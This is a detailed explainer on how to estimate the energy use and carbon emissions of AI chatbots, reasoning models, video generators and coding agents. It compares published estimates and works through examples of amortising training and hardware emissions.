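OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the second step uses Epoch AI's own estimate. The fourth step, which Epoch AI supported with prices, is the weakest. Renting enough H100s to write a million tokens with the largest Llama would cost about 22 cents at full speed, but providers charged $3.50 on average. Those prices alone imply that the chips reach about 6% of full speed, though the true share would be higher if the price includes profit. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) uses a similar formula and gives 30 to 60% as typical. Using that range in Epoch AI's calculation, with nothing else changed, would cut the result to between 0.05 and 0.1 Wh. Epoch AI acknowledges that other reasonable assumptions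 give results from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

According to Epoch AI, the recalculation came out ten times lower mainly because the assumed answer was shorter. The newer chip, the smaller number of active parameters and the lower power draw account for the rest. Oviedo and colleagues instead describe the 2.9 Wh figure as an outdated estimate that ignored batching. Epoch AI's explanation is more specific and easier to check. If electricity use is proportional to answer length, the 2.9 Wh estimate falls to about 0.44 Wh for 300 output tokens, which is within the middle half of Oviedo and colleagues' simulated results.

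In August 2026, Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) still cited the old figure as evidence that electricity use could be ten times higher than the organisation's own estimates. The organisation had produced those estimates by asking several chatbots and doubling their answers to allow for training. Asking a chatbot is a poor method because a chatbot can't measure its own electricity use and can only draw on what other people have written. The Energy Institute reports that ChatGPT estimated its own use at 0.1 to 1 Wh per query, and that Grok, a rival chatbot, estimated its own at 0.02 to 0.05 Wh.

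### Why so many estimates land near 0.3 Wh

Sam Altman said a ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. He gave so little detail that Oviedo and colleagues could not tell whether he had measured the number or estimated it. Altman has access to records that outsiders lack, so his figure has some value as a check on their results, but it can't be used to calculate the energy of any particular answer.

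Jegham and colleagues (2025) estimated 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o answer of 300 tokens. They started from how fast OpenAI's API delivers text, inferred the probable hardware, and added data-centre overhead. This method works for any commercial model that outsiders can time, but outsiders can't see how many customers share the hardware. A server that delivers 50 tokens per second to one customer could be serving five others or a hundred, and the energy per answer differs greatly between the two.

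People often cite the agreement among these results as confirmation. Dividing each figure by the length of the answer gives a less tidy picture:

| Estimate | Energy per query | Output tokens | Energy per 1,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, ChatGPT in 2023 | 2.9 Wh | 2,000 | 1.5 Wh |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh | 500 | 0.6 Wh |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 300 | 1.4 Wh |
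| Oviedo and colleagues, large open models | 0.31 Wh (median) | 300 (median) | about 1.0 Wh |
| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | Unknown |

The two per-token estimates for GPT-4o differ by more than a factor of two, and the higher one almost matches de Vries's 2023 figure, which also includes the energy for a long prompt. For a short text answer from a large 2025 model, 0.3 Wh is still a sensible central value, and the true figure is probably within a factor of two or three of it. If the length of the answer is known, multiplying it by about 1 Wh per thousand output tokens gives a better estimate.

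These estimates don't cover long prompts or long hidden reasoning. Epoch AI calculates that a GPT-4o query uses about 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh with a 100,000-token document, though it notes that better algorithms could reduce these figures substantially. The estimates are also based on ageing hardware. In an industry benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues cite, Nvidia's B200 ran the largest Llama model about three times as fast per chip as its predecessor, the H100, though each B200 also draws more power.

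### How far a formula can go without measurements

Formulas are easy to use, but some get basic relationships wrong. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) includes a simplified estimator that depends only on a model's parameter count. It assigns an input token about 1.2 times the energy of an output token, although Ruf and Detyniecki's measurements strongly suggest that output tokens use more. A formula that counts only arithmetic leaves out the time chips spend fetching data.

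Including details of a model's internal design can make energy estimates more accurate. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), one such addition cut an existing formula's average error from 69% to 30% when the same version of the formula was used for many models. But developers of closed models don't publish those details.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) applies two estimators to the same records of AI agents writing software with closed models, and the central results differ by a factor of about 25. One estimator is EcoLogits, a widely used open-source tool. Giving both the same PUE only narrows the gap to a factor of 23, and giving both the same batch size changes the other estimator's total by 2.4%, so most of the difference must come from how each one models the chips' work. Agents reread long inputs many times, so the gap for a short chat would probably be smaller.

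### Inferring closed models from open ones

CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), the Sustainable AI Group method introduced above, replaces much of this guesswork with tests. The group tested more than 20 open models in over 2,400 runs, varying the chips, the batching and how it split each model across machines. The tests produced curves that relate a model's speed to its power use.

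Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that Sustainable AI Group matches each closed model to open ones by their published speeds, then bases its estimate on the open models' curves. Google's Gemini runs on Google's own chips, whose energy use outsiders cannot measure directly, so the group starts from the accelerator energy that Google disclosed in 2025 and adjusts it for each model's speed.

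By these estimates, one model can use more than 30 times as much energy as another on the same task. On average, the developers' most capable models use nearly four times as much as their lightest ones. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one in five comparisons.

The 30-fold spread describes differences between models, not the margin of error for any one of them. CLEER produces a range for each closed model, but the launch announcement gives no typical width for it. Speed alone leaves much uncertainty about energy use, because a provider can make a model faster by using more chips or by serving fewer people at once. Either may raise the energy per token while making the model look more like a small, efficient one.

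The group also calibrates CLEER against the few figures that companies have disclosed. This keeps its results realistic, but they can't independently confirm those disclosures. The dashboard's default PUE of 1.45, an American average, gives an energy estimate a third higher than Google's 1.09 would, so a comparison of providers needs each one's own PUE. CLEER is most useful for choosing between models and for a first emissions inventory, but a 20% difference between two models on the dashboard is too small to base a decision on.

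### Who benefits from a high or a low figure

Oviedo and his seven co-authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI computing and has an interest in low figures. They advise policymakers to avoid "alarmist claims" drawn from narrow benchmarks. The speeds they use come from benchmarks by Nvidia, which gains when its chips look fast. But they declare their employer and publish their inputs, and anyone can test the result by rerunning their formula with a lower speed. Altman also benefits from a low figure, and his can't be tested in this way.

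The interest in higher estimates is less direct. Trellis' *Sustainable AI tools, frameworks and best practices* reports that Sustainable AI Group offers its dashboard free and charges companies to build its figures into their carbon accounts. The group benefits if customers believe AI uses enough energy to need managing. Its founders, Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, also created AI Energy Score, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*. However, CLEER's tests use realistic batching, which lowers the estimates.

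Some providers want emissions compared because they expect theirs to be lower. In October 2026, the Swedish company Berget AI released a free method for calculating the emissions of each request. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) contrasts Sweden's clean electricity with the electricity in Texas. ML.ENERGY, a university project partly funded by the US National Science Foundation, has less at stake in such comparisons.

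Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its models compare in energy use. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap he hopes any provider who thinks CLEER is wrong will "prove it with some actual data".

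## Scale up to real use: reasoning, agents, video and whole institutions

An estimate of 0.3 Wh fits a short text answer from an ordinary chatbot, so multiplying it by the number of prompts typed assumes that most requests are of that kind. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, a coding agent may call its model dozens of times for one instruction, and a video generator uses far more energy than an ordinary or reasoning chatbot.

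### Long reasoning

Oviedo and colleagues reran their simulation with a median of 5,000 output tokens instead of 300, to represent reasoning models. The median energy per query rose 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh. Their speed data stopped at 4,000 output tokens, and they assumed servers maintain the same speed beyond that. Real servers often slow down, so 3.91 Wh is probably somewhat low.

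Chung and colleagues measured the energy used per response on Nvidia's B200 chips, with realistic batching. Ordinary conversation averaged 717 output tokens and 184 joules (0.05 Wh). Hard problems with reasoning switched on averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), or about 10 times as many tokens and 25 times as much energy. Both energy figures cover only the chips.

The energy grew faster than the token count because long answers take up more of the chip's memory. The model keeps a working record of all the text so far, and as that record grows, fewer requests fit into one batch. On a single chip, Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning requests. A reasoning response used 11 times as many tokens as a conversational one and 2.1 times as much energy per token, or 23 times the energy overall. Applying a per-token figure from short answers to long reasoning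 will probably underestimate the energy used.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that the AI Energy Score benchmark puts the energy gap between reasoning and ordinary chat answers at about 30 times on average and 113 times for the worst queries. The benchmark runs one request at a time, so it can't measure the extra energy used when fewer requests are batched together. These multipliers vary because each compares different models and questions. Counting hidden reasoning tokens is better if the provider reports them. Otherwise, 10 to 30 times the energy of a chat answer is a reasonable guess for a hard problem.

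Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of a billion daily queries are long reasoning queries, total energy use rises from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh, and that tenth uses about 60% of it. They chose a tenth because long queries then make up about half of all tokens, which matches public data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

### Images and video

Most image generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over a set number of steps. The number of steps and pixels can therefore affect energy use as much as the size of the model. Chung and colleagues found that energy use varied 20-fold among image models. One with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28.

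*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of earlier studies, repeats MIT Technology Review's figure of 1,141 joules of chip energy (0.32 Wh) for one image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is similar to the energy for a short text answer. The review also cites a life-cycle study that estimated 7.8 grams of CO2e per image request, including users' devices, networks and hosting. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.32 Wh would produce 0.13 grams, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

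A video model must generate many frames and keep them consistent with one another, and published measurements of the energy this takes vary widely. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025), seven open models at their default settings used from 0.14 Wh to over 415 Wh per clip.

| Video | Source | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, which runs only 4 steps | *Video Killed the Energy Budget* | 0.14 Wh |
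| Wan 2.1 with 14 billion parameters | *Video Killed the Energy Budget* | 415 Wh |
| Open models on B200 chips | Chung and colleagues | 7 to 322 Wh |
| CogVideoX, five seconds | *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* | 944 Wh |

Results can differ widely even for the same model. Chung and colleagues' figures imply about 80 Wh for Wan 2.1, a fifth of the amount in the table. They ran it at a fairly low resolution on newer chips, which may explain much of the gap.

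*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the average video clip from commercial services uses 24.4 Wh for the chips alone. To learn what people generate, the study recorded 3.3 million public clips from OpenAI's Sora over 54 days in early 2026. They averaged about 6.5 seconds. The study then took a formula fitted to an open model and scaled it to match a July 2026 figure from Jegham and colleagues of 102.1 Wh for an eight-second 720p clip from Seedance 1.5, a commercial model. The estimate for the average clip is much lower because energy rises nearly with the square of resolution and length.

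Including idle machines, data-centre overhead, storage and training, the average is about 100 Wh per clip, which is close to the Seedance figure only by coincidence. Training makes up a third of this total, based on a guess that the industry does 20 to 40 training runs a year. Without training, a clip uses about 67 Wh, about as much as 200 to 300 short chat answers. The estimate is still fragile because the scaling depends on the one Seedance figure.

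Providers can't save much energy by batching videos the way they batch text. Coignion and colleagues report that the energy per video varied by no more than 3.3% when a chip handled one to four videos at a time. In their main scenario, they expect longer and sharper clips to raise the chip energy of an average video to 214 Wh by 2030, even with better chips and software.

### One scientist's log of a coding agent

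Coding agents keep detailed records, so their users can count tokens. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, counted the tokens from eight weeks of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens.

He estimates that this took about 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or about 600 times Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt. Multiplying his prompts by Google's figure would have given about 0.3 kWh.

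Almost all of the tokens were text that the model had already processed. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so whenever the agent runs a command or opens a file, its software sends the model the whole session again with the new result at the end. To avoid repeating the work, the provider stores the model's intermediate results and reloads them. The reloaded tokens, labeled "cache reads" in Anthropic's logs, made up 96% of Hausfather's total, while the text the model wrote made up 0.4%.

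Reloading a token from cache takes less energy than processing it for the first time, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads, and Hausfather assumes that the energy follows the same ratio. He uses 1% and 25% for his low and high cases.

The table reconstructs his main calculation from his rounded token shares and the Watershed framework's default factors (0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens). The totals are close to his.

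| | Tokens | Cache read at 1% of new input | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3.07 billion | 10 kWh | 98 kWh | 246 kWh |
| New input | 115 million | 37 kWh | 37 kWh | 37 kWh |
| Output | 13 million | 12 kWh | 12 kWh | 12 kWh |
| Total with a PUE of 1.1 | 3.2 billion | 65 kWh | 162 kWh | 324 kWh |

Only the first row changes, so the energy used by cache reads accounts for nearly the whole range. Ignoring caching and counting every input token at the full rate would give more than 1,100 kWh.

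The uncertainty is wider than 70 to 330 kWh, because Watershed's factors for new input and output are uncertain too. Ruf and Detyniecki's measurements suggest that input may need far less energy, relative to output, than Watershed assumes. But every output token takes more energy to write when the stored context is long, and Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed factors like theirs tend to underestimate agents' energy use for this reason.

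Hausfather also tried two other methods, and both gave results within his range. Both infer energy partly from Anthropic's prices, which weakens the support they give his estimate.

Repeating this exercise carries a risk of double counting. Claude Code writes several log lines for one model response and repeats the full token count on each, so adding up every line overstates the total by a factor of about 2.2. Hausfather had Claude write his analysis code, which at first counted his usage twice because the files were stored twice. He noticed only because the result looked too high.

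### Why another user's estimate is much lower

Hausfather says he uses these tools more than most people do. On his heaviest day, which he puts at 11 kWh, several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, got a much smaller figure of 41 Wh for his median session from his own Claude Code logs in January 2026.

Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that a GPT-4o query with a 100,000-token prompt and an answer of about 530 tokens uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so he assumed that the energy differs by the same factor:

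```
40 Wh = 100,000 × input rate + 530 × output rate
output rate = 5 × input rate
```

This gives about 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He set cache reads at a tenth of the input rate, or 39 Wh per million. He chose the 100,000-token case to be pessimistic. Epoch AI's figure for a 10,000-token prompt would have roughly halved his rates.

| Median session | Couch | Hausfather |
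|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 24 | More than 100 |
| Tokens | 0.59 million | About 10 million |
| Electricity | 41 Wh | About 600 Wh |
| Electricity per million tokens | 69 Wh | About 60 Wh |

Couch and Hausfather nearly agree on the energy per token, though Couch's figure is higher. Hausfather's sessions use about 15 times as much electricity because they process about 17 times as many tokens. An office estimating its coding agents' electricity use should therefore start with its own logs, not with either man's figure per session or per prompt.

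Couch and Hausfather are closer in daily energy use than in energy use per session, because Couch runs two or three agents at once for hours. He estimates that his median day uses 1,300 Wh, compared with an average of 3,000 Wh for Hausfather.

Couch also checked his result against company-wide figures for Anthropic. His use cost about $17.50 a day, or 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year would imply an average of 85 megawatts for running its models. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated more than 80 megawatts. The agreement makes a tenfold error less likely but doesn't show much more than that, because subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than the listed prices suggest.

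### A whole university

An institution has both light and heavy users, and rarely has token counts for any of them. To model Australian universities, Garland and Heneghan simulated six kinds of requests, from general chat to deep problem solving, and calculated each request's energy use from its length and the hardware that serves it.

| Kind of request | Median energy | Mean energy |
|---|---|---|
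| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| Long document | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
| Answer drawing on retrieved documents | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |
| All requests | 0.297 Wh | 0.797 Wh |

The mean for all requests is 2.7 times the median because a small share of requests uses most of the electricity. The top 10% of requests account for 58% of it, and the top 1% for 23%.

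In the 2026 scenario for a university with 20,000 students, staff and students type about 17 million messages a year. Some messages start agents, which brings the number of model calls to about 19 million. The 2030 scenario has about 65 million messages and 140 million calls. The table shows the electricity estimates that different shortcuts would give.

| Calculation | 2026, observed use | 2030, heavy use |
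|---|---|---|
| Median energy × messages typed | 5.1 MWh | 19 MWh |
| Median energy × all model calls | 5.8 MWh | 42 MWh |
| Mean energy × all model calls | 15.4 MWh | 112 MWh |
| Full model | 17.3 MWh | 287.4 MWh |

For 2026, the usual shortcut in the top row is too low by a factor of 3.4, mostly because it uses the median instead of the mean. For 2030 it is too low by a factor of 15, and even using the correct mean gives only 39% of the total. Agent calls carry much more text than chat messages, and by 2030 agents use 78% of the electricity while ordinary chat uses about 2%.

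The model depends heavily on assumptions. Garland and Heneghan had chip specifications and public speed tests to work from, and their predicted speeds fell within a factor of two of the measured ones in 12 of 13 tests that they had kept aside. They chose the following inputs themselves:

- the share of people who use AI in a given week, guided by surveys
- the number of messages per user, most likely 30 a week in 2026 and 80 in 2030, with the 2026 figure guided by usage reports from ChatGPT and two American universities
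- the mix of the six kinds of request
- how often a message starts an agent, how many calls the agent makes and how much text it adds
- the size and design of the commercial models, for which they used four large open models as stand-ins.

These choices give the 2026 result a range of 3 to 47 MWh. The modelled median of 0.297 Wh is close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but this is weak evidence about the heavy requests that use most of the electricity. The 58% share depends on the assumed mix of requests. The 2030 scenario assumes today's efficiency, so it describes the amount of computing work rather than predicting electricity use. If efficiency improves eightfold, the total falls from 287 to 36 MWh, still about twice the 2026 figure.

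A total of 17.3 MWh a year is small for a university, less than two average American households use. But the 2026 scenario may miss the heaviest users, judging by Hausfather's log. He estimates his own use at about 1.1 MWh a year, so sixteen people like him would use slightly more than the scenario's total for the entire university. In the model, all the university's agents together use about 1.4 MWh, or 8% of the total. The model also limits each call to 128,000 tokens, while Hausfather's calls averaged about 230,000. A university with a few dozen researchers who run agents all day should count their use separately.

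### When the bill is all there is

Many organisations know what they spend on AI and little else. The Watershed framework offers three methods, which it calls tiers, and recommends the most detailed one that the available data allow:

- The spend tier multiplies the bill by an average emissions figure for the industry.
- The activity tier multiplies token counts by an estimated energy per token, and then by PUE and carbon intensity.
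- The provider tier uses emissions per token that the AI company itself has published.

Bistline and colleagues apply all three to an imaginary financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. It sends 13.2 billion input tokens and receives 4.4 billion output tokens. The lower figures in the table are market-based, so they account for clean electricity the provider has bought. The higher ones are location-based and use the average emissions of electricity on the local grid.

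| Method | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Spend tier | 13.4 tonnes CO2e | Not separated |
| Activity tier | 5.4 tonnes | 3.7 tonnes |
| Provider tier | 4.5 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The spend tier uses 0.134 kg of CO2e per dollar, an average for American data processing and hosting. Leading AI models are expensive relative to the electricity they use, so the method overestimates their emissions. It could as easily underestimate emissions for a company whose provider sells below cost or runs on coal power. A price cut would also appear to reduce emissions even if the company used the same amount of AI.

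In the activity tier, processing the tokens uses 8.4 MWh, and data-center overhead (a PUE of 1.45) raises that to about 12.2 MWh. At 282 grams per kilowatt-hour, an average for part of the eastern United States, this electricity produces about 3.5 tonnes of emissions. A share of training adds 1.8 tonnes, and making the hardware adds a small remainder. A simpler version of this tier, which uses one energy figure for all tokens and the national average grid, gives 9.1 tonnes. Two estimates from the same token counts can therefore differ almost as much as an estimate from tokens and one from spending.

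The provider tier adds little information in this example, although it looks the most precise. The imaginary company's provider has published nothing, so Bistline and colleagues use Google's figures for Gemini instead, and their activity-tier energy factors come from the same Google study. Almost all of the difference between the two tiers comes from replacing the American average PUE of 1.45 with Google's 1.10 and using Google's slightly lower market-based carbon intensity. Until more providers publish figures for individual models, most customers can do no better than the activity tier.

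Companies that use a model through an API usually have token counts in their logs. Companies that pay for chat subscriptions often don't, and a flat monthly fee is a poor guide to how much anyone used the service. When usage is billed by the token, the bill can serve as a rough check on electricity use. The imaginary company uses about 120 Wh per dollar and Couch about 75, so a $1,000 bill probably represents about 100 kWh, though that figure will change with prices.

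Agents need more care because the simple version of the activity tier doesn't account for cache reads. Applied to Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens, it would give about 3,700 kWh, about 22 times his estimate. Anyone using token counts from a coding agent should first separate cache reads from new input.

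## Add the share of training and of making the hardware

The estimates so far mostly cover the electricity used to answer a request. The formula also adds a share of the emissions from training the model and making the chips, since both must happen before a provider can sell any answers. Each share is a large one-time total of emissions divided by a very large number of answers, and providers rarely publish either number.

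### Final runs, research and serving

"Training" often means only the final run, the computation that produces the released model. According to Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI, the final run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Before a final run, developers also use energy to test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

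In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them to estimate how much three companies spent on final training runs. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

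| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

All research computing therefore cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs alone. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and leaving out that model's training lowers the share to about 12%.

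These are shares of spending, not of operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips used for experiments are idle more often. Spending may still be the better guide to emissions, because an idle chip draws some power and making it caused the same emissions however much it is used.

The best current evidence on how companies divide computing between research and serving comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's split at roughly even in 2025, with a larger share for research in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI draws on press reports that imply total expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training. Even if Anthropic had spent everything else on serving customers, training would have taken 42% of its computing budget.

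Serving has a much larger share in an older breakdown. Rottenberg and colleagues cite 2022 figures from Facebook of 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for serving. The breakdown covers many kinds of AI, including the systems that recommend posts, so it is a poor guide to a company that mainly develops language models.

Inference can still use far more energy than a popular model's final training run. If final runs again took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2025, serving used about ten times as much computing as those runs. Training therefore looks small or large depending on whether the estimate includes the research behind the final run.

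### Spreading a training run over its answers

Amortisation spreads a one-time cost over all the uses it serves. For a language model, the usual calculation is:

```
training share of an answer = training emissions × tokens in the answer
                              / tokens the model processes in its lifetime
```

Meta is one of the few developers to publish training emissions, but its figures are easy to misread. Its description of Llama 3.3 70B gives 11,390 tonnes of CO2e in the text and 2,040 tonnes in the table. The larger number is the total for the three sizes of an earlier release, Llama 3.1. Meta lists 420 tonnes for the 8-billion-parameter version, 2,040 for the 70-billion version and 8,930 for the 405-billion version.

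The electricity use confirms that 2,040 tonnes is the right figure for the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta reports 7.0 million chip-hours at 700 watts, or 4.9 GWh. To reach 11,390 tonnes, generating that electricity would have to emit about 2,300 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than twice as much as a typical coal plant.

The table shows the share of training emissions assigned to a 400-token answer. The last column assumes that all research emitted 10.4 times as much as the final run, which is the ratio of OpenAI's spending on the two.

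| Tokens in the model's lifetime | Llama 3.3 70B alone (2,040 t) | The mistaken total (11,390 t) | Llama 3.3 70B with research (21,250 t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.08 g | 0.46 g | 0.85 g |
| 100 trillion | 0.008 g | 0.046 g | 0.085 g |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.0008 g | 0.005 g | 0.0085 g |

At 1 Wh per thousand output tokens and 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the same answer causes 0.16 grams of emissions. Training could therefore add anywhere from almost nothing to five times as much as the electricity. Including research changes the result about tenfold, and varying the number of tokens the model produces over its lifetime changes it a hundredfold.

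*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* repeats the mistake of attributing the 11,390 tonnes to Llama 3.3 70B. Bistline and colleagues round the figure to 10,000 and spread it over 100 trillion tokens. In their example of a financial company, training then makes up 32 to 56% of total emissions. They attribute this range to the lifetime token count, but it seems to come from how they count the electricity, since a cleaner supply lowers the total and so raises training's share. When they vary the token count from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, training's share falls from 83% to 5%.

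If the training figure were 2,040 tonnes instead of 10,000, the company's share of it would fall from 1.8 tonnes to about 0.4, or from about a third of its location-based total to 9%. The 10,000-tonne default may still suit a larger model, since it is close to what Meta reports for its 405-billion-parameter version.

### The missing token count

Bistline and colleagues base their figure of 100 trillion tokens on about 100 million daily users, 500 tokens per query and two years of service. Those inputs give 100 trillion only if each person asks nearly three questions a day. Coding agents can reach that total much faster. Hausfather logged 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks, so about 31,000 people working as he does would use 100 trillion in eight weeks.

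But 96% of his tokens were cache reads, text that the model had already processed. If an estimator counts every cache read as a full token, the share of training assigned to every other token shrinks. Input raises a similar problem. Bistline and colleagues assign the same amount to input and output tokens, so a 400-token answer to a 1,200-token prompt gets four times the amounts in the table.

A provider that serves its own model could answer these questions from its records, though it may not want competitors to know how much the model is used. Meta can't do this for Llama, because anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere.

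Outsiders also have trouble estimating the training emissions of closed models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kaplan puts most of the company's 2026 models at no more than 10^26 operations, and many at considerably less. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more.

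If chips like Meta's reach 15 to 35% of their full speed, the range that Denain and Wu assume for most training, a run of 10^26 operations takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours. At Meta's average of 0.29 kg per chip-hour, it would emit roughly 23,000 to 54,000 tonnes. More efficient chips or cleaner electricity would lower the result. Assuming twice as many operations would double it, so Kaplan's correction matters for anyone who has calculated Claude's training emissions from public estimates. The correction applies to the training of released models, and the experiments behind them add further emissions.

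### Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh and Mistral's 1.14 grams

Ostrovsky's July 2026 estimate of 0.6 Wh per chatbot reply is one of the few that include development, though he doesn't say how large that part is. If answering takes 0.3 Wh and research uses as much electricity as answering, the total is 0.6 Wh, so the estimate fits what Epoch AI reports about OpenAI. Adding a share of training to the 0.6 Wh would count training twice.

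Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, ADEME, on a life-cycle study of its model. It estimated 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer, about 38 times Google's figure of 0.03 grams for a median Gemini prompt.

Training probably doesn't explain the gap. Elsworth and colleagues call the 1.14 grams a marginal impact, which normally means what one more answer adds, and that wouldn't include a training run that has already finished.

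Part of the gap comes from how Google counts its electricity. Its figure of 0.03 grams takes credit for clean electricity the company has bought. At the average emissions rate of the grids that supply its data centres, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, the same prompt causes about 0.09 grams of emissions. Mistral's figure is still 12 times as high.

The two companies also measured different things. Mistral assessed one large model, Mistral Large 2, while Google's median may be for a much smaller one, and Google doesn't state the length of its answer. These differences could explain a several-fold gap, but 1.14 grams is high even for a large model. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, emitting that much from electricity alone would take 2.9 Wh, about seven times the 0.4 Wh that the rule of 1 Wh per thousand tokens gives for 400 tokens. Either Mistral's servers were far less efficient than the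 rule implies, or Mistral assigned much more of the emissions from hardware manufacturing to each answer than Google did. The headline figure doesn't separate electricity from manufacturing, so it is safest to use it only for Mistral Large 2.

### Chips and buildings

Embodied emissions come from mining materials, making chips and servers, and building data centres. They are usually smaller than the emissions from electricity. In Google's total for a median prompt, electricity accounts for 0.023 grams, and the remaining 0.010 grams comes mostly from making the accelerators, processors and memory.

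Elsworth and colleagues report that the emissions per prompt from making the hardware fell 36-fold in a year, slightly more than the electricity per prompt did. Each prompt needed less machine time, so it accounted for a smaller share of the emissions from making each machine. Faster software therefore reduces hardware emissions per prompt as well as electricity use, provided the operator uses the freed machines for other work.

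Bistline and colleagues calculate the share from a single chip. According to Nvidia, making one H100 card causes 164 kg of CO2e, 42% of it from the memory. They assume that the card lasts four years and processes 2.4 billion tokens a year:

```
164 kg / (4 years × 2,400 million tokens a year) = 0.017 kg per million tokens
0.017 kg per million tokens × 400 tokens         = 0.007 g per answer
```

The result is close to Google's 0.010 grams, but it covers only the card. Bistline and colleagues say the rest of the server, the racks, the network and the building add 25 to 40%, which their default appears to leave out. Including these parts raises the share to about 0.009 grams.

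Assumptions about speed and lifespan matter more than that omission. Processing 2.4 billion tokens a year means averaging 76 per second, about a quarter of the per-chip speed in the busy H100 server example above. At that higher speed, the hardware share would fall by about three-quarters. Replacing the card after two years instead of four would double the share. Amazon's cloud business assumes that server racks last six years and buildings last 50, so a building adds little to any one answer unless its owner abandons it early.

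Hardware makes up a larger share of the total where electricity is clean. Google's 0.010 grams for hardware is about 30% of the company's own total, but only 11% of the total calculated with the local grid's average emissions. For the financial company, manufacturing accounts for 4 to 11%. Careful estimates of hardware emissions therefore matter more for a model that runs on hydropower than for one that runs on gas.

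### Distilled and retired models

Google trains some Gemini models by distillation, in which a small model, the student, is trained on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The student needs less computation to train than it would without a teacher. Anyone estimating the student's training emissions has to decide whether to include part of the teacher's.

Bistline and colleagues say a model trained on examples from a "teacher" model shouldn't be assigned a share of the emissions from training the teacher. They do count the electricity that the teacher used to write the examples. They compare this to the accounting for recycled aluminium, which includes the emissions from reprocessing but not those from the original smelting. Their rule avoids counting the teacher's training twice, and it rewards developers for making efficient models.

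The recycling rule can also make a model trained on another model's answers seem to have used almost no energy. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Those exchanges would have used about 4 MWh at 0.3 Wh each, or about 50 MWh if all were long reasoning answers. Under the rule, MiniMax would count only that electricity, a tiny fraction of what it took to develop Claude.

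The rule works as long as the teacher model has customers of its own, because its training emissions can then be divided among its answers to them. If a company trains a large model only to teach smaller ones and never releases it, those emissions should count toward the emissions from developing the smaller models.

A provider also has to estimate how many tokens a model will process over its lifetime before it knows when it will retire the model. Suppose a developer expects 100 trillion tokens from a model whose training emitted 2,040 tonnes, and so assigns 0.008 grams to each 400-token answer. If it withdraws the model after 20 trillion tokens, the correct share was 0.041 grams, and four-fifths of the training emissions were left out of the earlier accounts.

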